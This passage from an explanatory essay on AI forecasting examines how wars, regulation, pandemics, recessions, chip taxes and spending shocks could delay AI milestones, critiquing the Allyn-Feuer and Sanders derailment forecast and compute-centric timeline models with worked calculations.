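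Even without an agreement, one company's pause could make another more likely. Amodei argues that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices when recruits say they chose Anthropic because of those practices. If he is right and the same applies to pauses, voluntary slowdowns will tend to come in groups. But a rival might instead use a pause to catch up.

When interruptions come in groups, long delays can become much more likely even if the average delay stays the same. Suppose the interruptions in the ten-year example always come in pairs. Pairs arrive at a rate of 1.5% a year, and each pair causes a ten-year delay. The mean total delay is still 1.5 years, and the chance of any interruption falls from 26% to 14%. But the chance of a delay of ten years or more rises from 4% to 14%.

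Delays can also overlap. If a war closes chip factories for five years and a recession stops investment during the same five years, adding the delays gives ten years, but the real delay may be only five.

Finally, the model assumes that progress resumes at its old speed from where it stopped, but progress may instead catch up. In the earlier example of a compute-centric model, spending doubled and effective compute grew 8.4-fold each year. If spending stayed flat for one year while chips and algorithms kept improving at the usual rate, the delay would be log(2) ÷ log(8.4) years, or about four months. If investors then spent enough to return to the old path before the milestone was due, there could be no delay.

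Recovery can also be incomplete. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon. This result requires algorithmic progress to slow as much as compute growth. The paper's test on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, supports the link between training compute and time horizon but provides less evidence about whether algorithmic progress would slow that much.

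Suppose a war stops progress four years into a ten-year path. Work resumes five years later, but at half speed. The remaining six years of progress take twelve, so the milestone arrives in year 21 rather than year 15, as the simple model would predict. A forecaster who estimates D from the length of the war alone would miss six of the eleven years of delay.

A lasting slowdown can happen without a war. One of the models by Lifland and Jurkovic halves the rate of compute growth from 2029 if superhuman coders have not arrived by then, because companies may find it hard to keep raising investment. This doesn't affect simulations in which those coders arrive by 2028. In the others, the delay is longer the more progress remains to be made when the slowdown begins.

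## Multiplying in the chance that war, regulation, pandemic or depression prevents arrival

To forecast whether AI will arrive by a fixed deadline, a forecaster needs only the derailment probability, the chance that an interruption makes AI miss that deadline, rather than a full distribution of delays. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the fullest published forecast of this kind, and it puts the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%.

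Ari Allyn-Feuer was then a director of AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had placed highly in several forecasting competitions. They wrote the paper for a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose judges had put the probability between about 10% and 45%.

The milestone is demanding. Transformative AGI can do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less, which the paper interprets as already being in use at scale by 2043. A superhuman AI that cost too much to replace most workers would not count.

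### The ten steps

The forecast multiplies the probabilities of ten events, all of which the authors consider necessary:

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
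| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The calculation uses the chain rule of probability:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

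The chain rule is exact even for dependent events, provided that each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps. Some critics objected that probabilities can be multiplied only if the events are independent, but that restriction applies only to unconditional probabilities.

Most of the pessimism comes from the technology. The five technical steps give 1.1% on their own, and the five derailment factors multiply to:

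0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 38%

Allowing for outside events therefore divides the forecast by about 2.7, whereas the running-cost step divides it by more than six. Even if nothing could derail progress, the forecast would be far below the judges' range.

Multiplying by the same 38% chance of avoiding derailment takes only 0.7 percentage points off a forecast of 1.1%, but it would take 37 points off an optimist's forecast of 60%. Someone who rejects the paper's view of the technology still has to decide whether a 62% chance of derailment is reasonable.

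### Base rates and guesses

For most of the outside events, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate how likely the event is and then how often it would delay AGI past the deadline.

The authors base their depression estimate on the Great Depression. They count it as the only depression in American history that slowed technology, because US patent applications fell by over 40% and didn't regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. One such depression in about 200 years implies a 0.5% chance per year, or roughly 10% over twenty years. They assume that half of such depressions would not delay AGI past the deadline, which leaves a 5% chance of derailment.

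One such depression in 200 years is very little data. If these depressions arrive at random, that record is compatible with anything from about a 0.5% to a 38% chance of one over twenty years (a 90% confidence interval). If half of them still derail progress, as assumed, the chance of avoiding derailment could be from 81% to 99.7%. The final forecast would vary only between 0.34% and 0.42%.

No data supports the assumption of one half. One critic suggested one in ten instead, because earlier financial crises had not visibly slowed the growth of AI models.

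For natural pandemics, the authors start from research that implies a risk of about 1% a year of a pandemic as bad as the Spanish flu, which by their figures killed about 1% of humanity:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

They then put the probability of derailment at 5%, which implies that about two in seven such pandemics would delay AGI past the deadline. They don't calculate that share, but they give reasons why it should be well below 100%. For example, vaccines might arrive quickly, the delay might be short, or the pandemic might come after AGI.

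Engineered pandemics have no comparable history, so the authors convert other people's forecasts into twenty-year risks. A 2008 survey on catastrophic risks gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill over a billion people by 2100, which converts to about 2%. A tournament team's median forecast also converts to about 2%. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* gives a 3% chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic within a century, or 0.6% in twenty years. The authors multiply this by ten to get 6%, assuming that a pandemic bad enough to derail AGI is ten times as likely as an existential one. They consider lowering this range because some pandemics would come too late, and raising it because AI may make pathogens easier to design. They settle on 5%.

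| Derailment | Chance of the event | Share that miss the deadline | Derailment probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Not estimated | Not estimated | 30% |
| Delay caused by AI | Not estimated | Not estimated | 10% |
| War | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Natural pandemic | 18% | About 28% (implied) | 5% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2–6%, before adjustments | Not estimated | 5% |
| Depression | 10% | 50% | 5% |

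The figures for regulation and for delay caused by AI are guesses, as the authors acknowledge. They give examples of technologies that societies have restricted, including biological weapons, nuclear power and human cloning. These show that restriction happens, but to estimate a rate, one would also have to count the technologies that governments could have stopped and didn't. There is no base rate for AI-caused delay, which covers the possibility that early AGIs slow further progress, or persuade people to, perhaps because they foresee a catastrophe.

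The estimates for pandemics and depression have the most historical evidence behind them and the least effect, together dividing the forecast by 1.17. The two guesses together divide it by 1.6, and the war estimate, which is based mainly on other forecasters' work, divides it by 1.4.

### Whether long chains are biased

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has called this way of forecasting the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster can divide almost any event into stages, give each a modest probability, and get a tiny probability for the whole. Ten stages at 90% each give 35%, and ten at 80% give 11%. Small errors also compound, so if each of ten estimates is nine-tenths of the correct value, the product is too low by a factor of almost three.

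The best-known failure of this method is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver described six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to 1.6%. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than the forecaster first thought, so the chance of surviving the sixth should have been higher than 50%.

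The same thing can happen with a technology. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each of five steps has a 90% chance, and if it is hard, each has a 20% chance. Before any step has succeeded, each therefore has a 55% chance. Multiplying 55% by itself five times gives 5%. But every success makes it more likely that AGI is easy, so the correct conditional probabilities rise along the chain:

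55% × 77% × 87% × 89% × 90% ≈ 30%

A forecaster who forgot to update would be wrong by a factor of six, even though 55% is the right unconditional probability for every step.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipate the objection and discuss Silver's mistake. They concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but deny that they missed other routes to AGI or failed to condition each probability on the earlier steps. They say that the steps are too general to rule out particular designs, and that they would have given much lower figures for cheap chips and for new factories and power plants if they had not assumed that the earlier steps succeeded.

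They also apply the same framework to 2100 and get 41%, which shows that multiplying many probabilities doesn't have to give a small number. The result is weaker evidence that the 2043 probabilities are right, because the authors chose the 2100 probabilities by the same kind of judgment.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is sometimes reasonable. Businesses do it to predict how many website visitors will buy something. But a business can measure how many people pass each stage, and nobody can take similar measurements for the stages leading to AGI.

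### What the derailment factors are conditional on

Another criticism is that a 62% probability of derailment looks far too high. If the technical steps have only about a 1% chance of succeeding by 2043, then in the futures where they do succeed, they probably finish just before the deadline. That leaves almost no time afterwards for a war or pandemic to derail anything.

Sanders replied that the derailments come before the technical steps are complete. On this reading, the forecast has two parts:

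P(arrival by 2043) = P(on track without interruptions) × P(not derailed, given on track)

This is a sound way to divide the problem. The 1.1% forecast assumes no interruption, and multiplying it by the 38% gives an unconditional forecast. A pandemic in 2030 can count as a derailment because it delays AGI that would otherwise have arrived in 2041.

This also answers another critic, who asked why a war would make AGI impossible rather than just harder. The 70% is the chance that no war delays AGI past the deadline, including futures where a war happens and AGI still arrives in time.

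But the evidence has to fit the same reading. The paper's higher risks of war and regulation come from imagining how rivals and governments would react to AGI that already exists or is visibly close. Those reactions would be possible only late in the period, whereas the base rates for pandemics and depressions apply to all twenty years. Sanders defended this by saying that expensive AGI would come well before the cheap, widely used kind. A ten-year gap would give the world plenty of time to react, but with a one-year gap the higher risks would apply only briefly.

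Some of the factors also seem to describe today's world rather than a world on track to AGI. Sanders accepted that the war estimate might depend too much on the current concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan, since an earlier step assumes that chip production grows massively. For depressions, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use the historical rate of 0.5% a year, but critics argued that the rate would be lower in an economy where AI was already doing much of the work.

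### Counting the same obstacle twice

Heavy regulation would probably slow research and data centre construction. If so, most futures in which all the technical steps succeed have no heavy regulation, and lowering the probability of arrival by another 30% for regulation counts the same obstacle twice.

Suppose the technical steps have a 10% chance of success without heavy regulation and a 2% chance with it, and that heavy regulation has a 30% chance of happening. The correct forecast is:

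0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% = 7.6%

A forecaster can also reach 7.6% by starting with 10%, which assumes no heavy regulation, and multiplying by the chance of avoiding derailment. Heavy regulation has a 30% chance of happening and would prevent 80% of successes, so the chance of derailment is 30% × 80% = 24%, and the forecast is 10% × 76% = 7.6%. Multiplying 7.6% by 76% again would mistakenly count regulation twice and give 5.8%.

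Allyn-Feuer and Sanders seem to double-count regulation to some extent. In explaining why the world might not build enough power plants, they mention increasingly strict AI regulation and the cooperation that developers would need from regulators, so their 46% for chips and power already includes some of the risk from regulation. The overlap is probably small, since most of their doubts about that step concern cost and construction time. They also expect progress towards AGI to make regulation much more likely, which calls for a correction in the opposite direction.

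The outside events can also overlap with one another. Sanders and his co-author list an economic depression among the ways a pandemic could delay AGI, but they also count depressions separately. One reader pointed out that the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War were hardly independent. Sanders thought the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century looked fairly independent. He also said that he and his co-author had tried to estimate each risk assuming the others did not happen. If they succeeded, it is correct to multiply their estimates together.

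If the five figures are in fact unconditional, the error from multiplying them is still limited. The chance of avoiding all five derailments can't be higher than 70%, the lowest single factor, or lower than 15%, which is what remains if the derailments never overlap and their probabilities add up to 85%. The forecast is 1.1% before derailments are counted, so it would end up between 0.16% and 0.74%. Overlap can't add much to a forecast that starts so low, but it could matter a great deal to someone with a higher technical estimate.

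A larger omission is that the chain has no separate factor for outside events that speed AI up.

### When the milestone is closer

AI has advanced quickly since 2023, especially in coding, and the first three technical estimates now look too low. Even in 2023, critics pointed out that GPT-4 could write text for far less than $25 an hour. Progress in coding is weaker evidence about the other two steps, robots and chip factories. For illustration, raising the first three estimates to 90% each and leaving those two unchanged increases the technical chance from 1.1% to 20%. Multiplying that by the original derailment factors gives a forecast of 7.6%.

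A forecaster who expects faster progress shouldn't keep the original derailment factors. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who expect transformative AGI within 5 or 10 years to "substantially reduce our forecasts of derailment". Many forecasters now expect major milestones within that time. In their mid-2026 update, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their timelines had become slightly shorter and they were somewhat more confident in their modelling. The advice applies more clearly to their milestones, such as the Automated Coder, because these are less demanding than transformative AGI.

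The paper doesn't specify how large the reduction should be. One way to estimate it is to assume the derailment risk is constant over the twenty years and shorten the period. The table shows the resulting chance of avoiding all five derailments when the deadline comes soon after the expected arrival. The second row leaves the risks of regulation and AI-caused delay unchanged, in case they depend on AI's progress rather than on time.

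| Assumption | 20 years | 10 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five risks shrink with time | 38% | 61% | 78% |
| Only war, pandemic and depression shrink | 38% | 49% | 55% |

A forecaster who expects AGI in five years could therefore defend a derailment probability of 22% or of 45%, using the same original estimates.

Derailment becomes even less likely if the forecaster expects AGI earlier but keeps the 2043 deadline. If each interruption delays AGI by five years, AGI due in 2040 would miss the deadline after one interruption, while AGI due in 2031 would miss it only after three. The authors thought that transformative AGI, if it arrived by 2043, would probably arrive in the last five years, so a delay of a few years could derail it.

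A derailment probability therefore applies only to one deadline and one expected arrival date. The authors had to re-estimate all five factors for their 2100 forecast, and the new values multiply to 72%. They reason that AGI could recover from decades of interruption before 2100, so only lasting obstacles would matter. Yet their figures imply a 28% chance that outside events prevent an AGI that was otherwise on track, including 10% for war alone. This is close to being a probability that AGI never arrives, and the paper gives much less support for it than for the 2043 figures.

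Neither set of factors gives a forecast for 2060. When a reader asked about 2053, Sanders had to make a new guess of perhaps 3%. The war estimate shows how the method could be extended to any deadline. It already separates a 40% chance of severe war from a 75% chance that such a war causes a long enough delay, so a hazard rate could replace the 40% and a delay distribution could replace the 75%.

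## Shocks to spending and computing power

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had to guess the probability that a depression would delay AI past their deadline. Compute-centric models can replace part of that guess with a calculation, because in them more spending buys more computing power, which brings the milestone sooner. A forecaster who knows how much a recession, a chip tax or an investment boom would change spending can calculate how far the forecast date would move.

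### Losing compute once, and growing more slowly

Effective compute is the product of three quantities, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, writes the sum as follows, where software means the efficiency of algorithms:

growth of effective compute = growth of software + growth of operations per dollar + growth of spending

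The effect on dates is easiest to see if only compute grows. Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times as much compute as developers have today, and compute grows fourfold a year. The largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Then:

years to arrival = log(1,000) ÷ log(4) ≈ 5

If a milestone requires 1,000 times today's compute and compute grows fourfold a year, developers reach it in about five years. Losing half their compute once, then resuming growth at the same rate, would delay them by log(2) ÷ log(4) years, or six months. A year without any growth would delay them by a year. If growth fell to twofold a year from the start and stayed there, they would need log(1,000) ÷ log(2) ≈ 10 years to reach the milestone.

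The one-off loss and the flat year each cause a delay that doesn't depend on how far away the milestone is. A lasting fall to twofold growth doubles whatever time remains, so it adds five years to a five-year wait but six months to a six-month wait. A mild but lasting slowdown can also cause a longer delay than a crash followed by normal growth. A permanent fall from fourfold to threefold growth would delay a milestone five years away by 1.3 years, slightly more than the sudden loss of 80% of all compute would.

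Developers also improve their algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, estimates that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year, although the 95% confidence interval is about 2 to 37. If that progress continues regardless of what happens to compute, effective compute grows 14-fold a year and every shock to compute causes a shorter delay. The table shows the delay to a milestone that would otherwise be five years away.

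| Event | Only compute grows | Algorithms also improve 3.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Developers lose half their compute once | 6 months | 3 months |
| Compute doesn't grow for one year | 1 year | 6 months |
| Developers lose 99% of their compute once | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| Compute growth falls to twofold a year for good | 5 years | 1.8 years |

### A 100% tax on AI chips

In the online discussion where Matthew Barnett described his timeline model, one participant argued that a worldwide 100% surtax on AI chips would delay AGI by only months, because effective compute more than doubles every year. The arithmetic supports this if the tax, like the tariff discussed earlier, causes a one-time loss of compute. A fixed budget then buys half as many chips, and the delay in the table is three to six months. If effective compute only doubled each year, the delay would be one year.

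A tax could also slow growth, if dearer chips made AI a worse investment. Fourfold growth in compute might consist of spending that grows 2.9-fold and operations per dollar that grow 1.4-fold. If the tax halved the compute that developers could buy and also led investors to raise spending only twofold a year, compute would grow 2.8-fold a year from a lower start:

log(2 × 1,000) ÷ log(2.8) ≈ 7.4 years

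The delay would then be 2.4 years instead of six months. Most of it would come from the investors' response, which the tax rate alone doesn't determine.

Another participant pointed out that a government that wanted a longer delay could raise the tax every year, for example so that the price of a chip including tax doubled every two years. Compute would then grow 2.8-fold a year instead of fourfold, and the milestone would arrive after 6.6 years, when the tax would be about 900%. Compute is growing so fast that a tax alone has to become extreme before it changes the growth rate much.

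A tax in only some countries would have less effect, since companies could build data centres elsewhere. Direct limits on chips could have more. One person in the same discussion saw a better than 10% chance of controls that would cut the largest developers' compute by over 99%. If compute then grew at its usual rate, a 99% cut would delay the milestone by two or three years. Controls that also held compute at the new level would delay it far longer, because developers could then rely only on better algorithms.

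### Cotra's spending path and Davidson's investment surge

All these calculations need a path for spending without the shock. Cotra (2020) built one of the first in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy on transformative AI (TAI). According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, which compares Cotra's inputs with superforecasters', the most expensive training run in this path costs $1 billion in 2025, and the cost doubles every two years until 2040, reaching about $180 billion. Spending growth then slows as spending approaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP, and then matches GDP growth of 3% a year. Davidson summarizes the same path as spending that doubles every two and a half years.

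Before spending reaches the 1% limit, nothing connects it to the state of the economy. To include a recession in the 2020s or 2030s, a forecaster would have to change the doubling time by hand. After the limit, a recession has an automatic effect, but a small one. Davidson's summary gives continuous growth rates of 3% for spending, 28% for operations per dollar and 28% for algorithms, or 59% in total. If a recession left GDP 10% lower for good, the delay would be:

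ln(1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ 0.59 ≈ 0.18 years, or about two months

In Cotra's model, if investors lost confidence in AI and the spending limit fell from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, the delay would be almost four years. The size of the economy matters much less than the share of it spent on AI. Cotra's evidence for that share includes the Manhattan and Apollo projects, which show what one country has spent on a technical goal but give little idea of how quickly private investors might withdraw.

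Davidson's Full Takeoff Model replaces the steady climb with a surge. When AI becomes able to automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, governments, technology companies and armed forces "wake up" to its potential, and investment rises as fast as it can. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* describes the growth rates after this point as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". Spending on the largest training run first grows at a continuous rate of about 97%, which is 2.6-fold a year. Most of that comes from giving the run a larger share of the world's chips. When that share can rise no further, growth falls to about 22%, the rate at which Davidson expects world chip production to expand. The report considers four comparisons. It treats the first as the least informative, and reaches 22% by averaging rough estimates based on the other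 three:

| Comparison | Continuous growth rate |
|---|---|
| Revenue of the whole chip industry | 6–18% |
| Revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker | 14–29% |
| Munitions production in wartime | 20–45% |
| Number of chip factories, if it doubles in the time it takes to build one | 14–35% |

A recession before the surge delays it, because AI takes longer to reach the 6% threshold. After the surge begins, Davidson expects chip production to limit compute more than willingness to pay does. A moderate fall in demand might then have no effect, because other buyers would take every chip the factories could make. Damage to the factories, for example in a war over Taiwan, would reduce compute directly.

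Developers could also catch up after an early slump. Davidson guesses that the largest training run could use at most about 10% of the world's computing power, and the largest run so far has used much less. Suppose a slump halves the largest run without affecting chip production. During the surge, the run's share of world compute grows at about 75% a year, so it returns to its earlier level in eleven months. Once the share reaches 10%, the run is as large as it would have been without the slump, so the slump doesn't delay milestones that arrive after that.

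The model also links AI spending to GDP. When AI raises GDP growth from 3% to 7%, spending on training grows four percentage points faster. By the same rule, if GDP stagnates for a year instead of growing by 3%, spending growth falls by three points, which is hardly noticeable against growth of 97%.

Davidson's median for AGI is 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 that Cotra's framework gives with the same compute requirement. Larger spending explains some of the difference, as do the automation of research and the use of large amounts of compute to run AI systems. The choice of spending path can therefore affect a forecast more than most recessions a forecaster might add to that path.

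### Epoch AI's two approaches to investment

Epoch AI's older model, which estimates compute requirements with a method called the Direct Approach, extrapolates spending from past data. It starts with a $61 million training run in 2023. Spending then grows by 146% to 246% a year (an 80% confidence interval) until it nears a limit between 0.014% and 1.5% of world output.

In October 2023 Epoch AI raised its model's growth rate for spending from a range of 34–91%, based on the very largest training runs, to a higher range based on all the significant runs in its data. The model's median limit on spending is about 0.14% of world output, or $165 billion at the 2023 level. Spending would take about 16 years to reach that limit at 63% a year, the middle of the old range, but just over seven at 196%, the middle of the new one. The formula in the model's appendix still has the lower rate, so anyone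 who rebuilds the model from it will be using the older assumption.

Each simulation draws one growth rate and applies it every year, so spending can't collapse in 2027 and recover in 2029. A short slump can still fall within the uncertainty about average growth. If spending grew by 196% in six years out of seven and not at all in the other, it would grow by an average of 153% a year, which is inside Epoch AI's range. With two flat years, the average would be 117%, well below that range. A forecaster who uses the model's distribution should therefore adjust for a slump only if it lasts longer than a year.

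Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates spending within the model. A single planner divides the economy's output between consumption and investment in chips, data centres, AI research and other capital, aiming to maximise the present value of all future consumption. Investment produces effective compute, which automates more tasks and so raises output, which pays for more investment. Adjustment costs make it more expensive to add capacity quickly, so an economy that loses a year of investment can't easily catch up by building twice as much the next year.

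In the basic version of this design, the planner foresees the future perfectly, so there are no bubbles or panics. An optional extension adds uncertainty about how much compute it takes to automate work. Investors then revise their beliefs as results come in, and investment can fall if AI does less than they expected. A banking crisis is harder to represent. It can reduce investment even when everyone is right about AI, because companies can't borrow. The model leaves this out because its planner controls the whole economy and never needs a loan. A forecaster would have to impose the fall in investment from outside, as in the older models.

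### How slower compute growth affects AI's time horizon

The table of delays gave two answers for every shock because algorithmic progress might or might not depend on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that it does. They forecast AI's time horizon at a given reliability, meaning the length of the tasks that AI completes 50% or 80% of the time. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

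dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute used for experiments. In the first equation, time horizon depends on effective training compute. In the second, algorithmic progress depends on experiments. A larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster, and a larger λ means extra experiments help more.

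The derivation has four steps.

1. From the first equation, the growth rate of Y is ε × (growth of C + growth of A). Here ε is the percentage by which time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%.
2. From the second equation, the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. When experimental compute grows steadily, this ratio settles at a constant value. If algorithms improved more slowly than that, the ratio would rise and speed them up, and if they improved faster, it would fall and slow them down. At the constant value, growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E. With compute growing as fast as it has, A gets halfway to this rate within months.
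3. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total. Therefore growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of total compute.
4. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been constant over that period. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute will halve the growth rate of time horizon.

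The paper estimates ε at about 0.45 and cites a separate estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. If compute grows fourfold a year, these values imply that time horizon doubles every 6.8 months, which is fairly close to the seven months METR measured from 2019 to 2025. If compute grew only twofold a year, the doubling time would be almost 14 months.

The longer delays in the table apply in this model, even though algorithms are improving. When developers lose half their compute, they also run fewer experiments, so their algorithms gradually fall behind the old trend. The total loss of effective compute is more than half, but effective compute also normally grows faster than compute alone, in the same proportion, so the delay is again six months. A 100% chip tax would cause a delay of about six months if this model is right, and three months if algorithms improve independently of compute.

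The paper tests whether ε is constant. If it is, the logarithm of time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute among AI models that share the same algorithms. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families suit this test because each contains models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way. The researchers measured the time horizons of the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred those of the Qwen models from benchmark scores. After they gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single shared slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in 30 data points. It explained 95% when they replaced each model's training compute with the least compute that could have made it equally good at predicting text.

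The line fits well across roughly four orders of magnitude of compute, but two families are a small sample, and the points level off slightly at the highest compute levels. A curve in which ε falls as compute rises explains 97% of the variation. If that curve is right, each further doubling of time horizon will need a larger proportional increase in compute than the last, and a slowdown will delay progress more than the main forecast implies.

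### OpenAI's own spending projection

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker base the forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assume that the number of operations a dollar buys keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and that compute keeps growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows about as fast as before until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

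AI with a 50% chance of completing a one-month task then arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute stays on its old trend. At 80% reliability, the one-month milestone arrives seven years later than it would on that trend. For one-week tasks at 50% reliability, the delay is only two years in the main forecast, but seven years if ε falls as compute rises.

The harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows in 2028. AI makes most of the progress towards an easy milestone before then. The same projection can therefore imply a delay of two years or seven, depending on the task length and reliability in the forecast question.

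The path reflects a company's plan to slow its spending growth and does not include a recession. Users can add one with the web tool the three researchers published, which converts any path of compute or spending into a forecast of time horizon, but they must decide how far spending would fall and when it would recover.

### If AI can speed up its own research

The equation for algorithmic progress has a term for experiments but none for researchers. Leaving researchers out is reasonable if they always have more good ideas than compute to test them. The omission also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. The paper states this and limits its forecast to the period before any such acceleration begins.

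Including human researchers in the model changes the result only slightly. The paper's appendix gives labour a weight of 0.67 and experiments a weight of 0.33, and uses the growth of OpenAI's staff, 1.6-fold a year, for the growth of labour. With these values, halving compute growth cuts the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

AI systems that do research could change the result much more, because their number can grow faster than a human workforce. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to keep time horizon on its old trend, based on the appendix's figures. No company could hire people that quickly, but if AI could do most research work, better algorithms and more chips might supply that much labour.

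Whether the process could sustain itself on a fixed number of chips depends on how much each round of research achieves. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run roughly twice as many AI researchers. If doubling the research effort then more than doubles efficiency, each round takes less time than the one before. If it less than doubles efficiency, progress slows down. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending has produced about 1.25 doublings of efficiency, which is enough for acceleration. The figure in the paper by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker is 0.95, just below the threshold of 1. Davidson warns of "massive uncertainty" in the historical data, so the evidence doesn't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down.

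The need to run experiments makes acceleration harder. If labour has a weight of only 0.67, the two estimates fall to 0.84 and 0.64, and AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would gradually slow down. Software-only acceleration would therefore require either higher returns to research than both estimates or AI researchers that can learn much more from each experiment.

If the acceleration happens, a shock to spending matters mainly before it starts. Suppose it starts when AI can complete one-week tasks half the time, and takes AI to one-month tasks soon afterwards. OpenAI's projected slowdown would then delay both milestones by about two years, whereas without the acceleration it would delay the one-month milestone by about four. A recession that began after the acceleration had started would have little effect, unless it was severe enough to make companies switch off chips they already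 owned.

### Spending and capability by late 2026

The slowdown in OpenAI's projection starts around 2028. Until then, the forecast that includes the slowdown and the forecast that extends the trend are almost the same, so data up to late 2026 can't confirm or refute the slowdown. Those data can test only the link between compute and time horizon.

By 2026, time horizon was doubling about every five months instead of every seven. Under the paper's estimates, that would require compute to grow about 6.5-fold a year. Part of the explanation may be faster spending, and part may be AI systems that help with research, which the paper's model excludes. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, rapid growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world as a whole, and Epoch AI expected this to continue through 2026. A recession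 would reverse the faster spending, but AI systems would continue to help researchers.

Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If chip production stopped, OpenAI could in principle still increase its compute seven- to tenfold by taking over everyone else's. That would sustain fourfold annual growth for about a year and a half. But OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used a little under half of the total, so they could only roughly double their combined compute, which is six months of growth at that rate. A forecast about the first company to reach a milestone should therefore include a smaller delay from a chip shortage than a forecast about AI in general.

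### Recessions and investment busts in published scenarios

Some AI scenarios include recessions, but they rarely quantify the effect on AI. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025) tells an alternative story about OpenBrain, the fictional leading company in *AI 2027*. In this version, a trade war causes what people call a "Second Great Depression". Many smaller AI companies collapse overnight, and almost all investors turn pessimistic. In late 2025, OpenBrain tries to build the world's largest data centre and "only" quadruples its total compute in a year.

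Fourfold growth is close to the historical rate for the largest training runs, so the depression in *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* causes no delay relative to that trend. It causes a delay only if OpenBrain would otherwise have grown faster. If the company had been on course for tenfold growth, it would have ended the year about eight months behind, measured at its normal pace of fourfold growth a year. To estimate the delay in a scenario like this, a forecaster needs to know what the company would have spent without the recession, which is harder to establish than what it spent.

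Lifland and Jurkovic's model halves the growth of compute from 2029 if superhuman coders haven't arrived. It is easier to use because it gives a date and a rate. But its slowdown is permanent, so it would exaggerate the effect of an ordinary recession, after which spending might return to its old path.

In a discussion with readers in 2026, one forecaster guessed that AI would be delayed by a year or two if willingness to invest in it collapsed. The forecaster thought a rich company such as Google would hire its failed rivals' researchers and buy their data centres cheaply, while Nvidia would accept lower profits on each chip rather than stop selling. If every American company gave up, development would continue in China, two or three years behind. A reader replied that chipmakers would stop building new factories after a crash, so the amount of compute added each year would stay about the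 same instead of growing.

Both arguments can be combined in one calculation, for a milestone that is five years away if compute keeps growing fourfold a year and algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold. If each year after a crash adds only as much compute as the last year before it, while algorithms improve as before, the milestone takes about nine years, a delay of almost four. If the surviving company also buys enough chips from its rivals to quadruple its own compute, the milestone takes about eight years. Cheap data centres therefore recover about one year of the delay, and the rest remains because factories stopped expanding. The delay would be longer if algorithmic progress depends on experiments, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume, because slower compute growth would also slow improvements in algorithms.

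## A war over Taiwan and the supply of chips

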